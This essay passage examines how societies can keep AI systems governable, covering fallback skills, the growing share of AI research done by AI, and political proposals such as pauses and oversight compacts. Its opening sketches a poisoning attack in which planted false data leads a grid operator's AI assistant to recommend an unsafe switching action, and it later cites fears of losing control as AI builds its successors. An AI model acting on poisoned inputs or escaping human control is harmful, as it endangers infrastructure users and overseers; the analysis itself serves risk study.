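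Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a possible failure in a power grid. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, fault reports and supplier notices. An attacker plants false information in one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired employee accepts the recommendation under pressure, and the switching strains neighbouring networks. Other programs then reuse the false information, which delays the search for the cause. If several grid operators bought the same assistant, they would share its weaknesses even if they had no other connection.

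Thapa and colleagues recommend giving such systems few permissions, isolating them from each other, and making their actions easy to undo. These measures preserve the conditions that made human expertise governable, but they also make the systems less useful. An assistant that cannot act on neighbouring systems cannot coordinate them, and better coordination is one of the main reasons to want one.

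A society of machine experts could therefore remain governable, but only with deliberate effort. Human specialists differ from each other naturally, whereas somebody has to pay for variety among machines, even though a single model would usually be cheaper.

### Bringing a skill back

Organisations sometimes restore an ability they have given up. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars, because satellite navigation (GPS) had made it seem unnecessary. The academy began teaching the subject again in 2015 because an enemy might hack or jam GPS. A skilled navigator with a sextant can get within a mile or two of the ship's true position, which is far less precise than GPS but good enough for crossing an ocean.

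The Navy had advantages that others may lack. Celestial navigation had not changed, the tables it requires were still in print, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. But it can replace GPS only for navigation, not for the precise timekeeping that telephone networks and power companies get from the satellites' signals.

A blackout in Ukraine shows the value of keeping the ability to operate a system manually. In December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had electricity again within six hours. A more automated network might have had fewer workers who knew how to do this, and fewer switches they could operate by hand.

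Both cases involved tasks that people had once done well enough by themselves. Work that only machines have ever done has no earlier human method to fall back on. If an AI system designed a power grid that no human team could run, engineers would need to build a fallback from the start, perhaps a simpler way of running the grid that supplied less power but that people could manage.

### Handing over AI research

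AI research deserves special attention because the people who would correct or replace a faulty AI system come largely from this field. If they could no longer work without AI, everyone who depends on them would be less able to recover from such a system.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic's September post put the share at under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

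Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, explains the 88% figure. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

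The two companies' figures measure different things, so they do not show that Anthropic has handed over more than Google DeepMind. Google's position is also less clear than the October report suggests. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the head of Google's AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

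METR, an outside organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which contributed mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

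AI research has reached the second step of the hospital example. The companies gain from using AI, and their rivals have followed. Switching it off would slow the laboratories down, but they still employ people who could carry on without it. It is less clear how long that will last if researchers mostly supervise. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's fear that if AI developed its successors alone, rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood" until people lost control of the systems.

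### The political answers

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 30, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

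The principle's effect depends on what Burnham means by control. If he means that a person must approve every decision, the principle would rule out driverless taxis, including any that saved lives. If he means that a society must remain able to withdraw any machine it uses, the taxis could stay, but governments would have to pay for fallbacks and limit how far essential services depend on one system. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it leaves the principle without legal force until other countries agree.

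The United States may not agree. On November 19 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). Reuters reported that earlier that month he had accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Falling behind is a reasonable concern, because a country that slowed down alone could lose both money and influence over how others use AI. But the same concern leads every competitor to hand over more control than it would if the others held back.

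Some people want to slow AI development until people can control it, much as Norbert Wiener wanted understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. Joy went further and proposed "relinquishment", giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then extended the ban to other countries. Joy thought verifying compliance would be difficult but possible. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. AI would also be harder to police than biological weapons because so much of it has ordinary commercial uses.

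AI companies have made more limited proposals. Anthropic would like the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", The Decoder reports. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, according to Huxiu. During that time the company could not use the model to develop the next one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a limit on AI's intelligence that would rise in stages.

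If a general pause delayed a life-saving technology by three months, and that technology would save 36,000 people a year, about 9,000 more people would die. By the break-even reasoning for unlimited losses, the pause would still be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a little over one in a million. But nobody can measure so small a change, and the pause might raise the chance of extinction if it only let less careful developers catch up.

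Amodei's cooling-off period would slow progress much less, because research could continue with the older model. If each new model made research 20% faster than the one before, a company that waited 75 days to use it would lose about 15 days of progress. A rival that ignored the rule for five generations of models would gain roughly two and a half months, a real advantage but probably not a decisive one.

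The waiting period would help only if somebody examined the model during it. METR's work inside Anthropic ran from August to October, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would fit about one such review before the new model started work on its successor.
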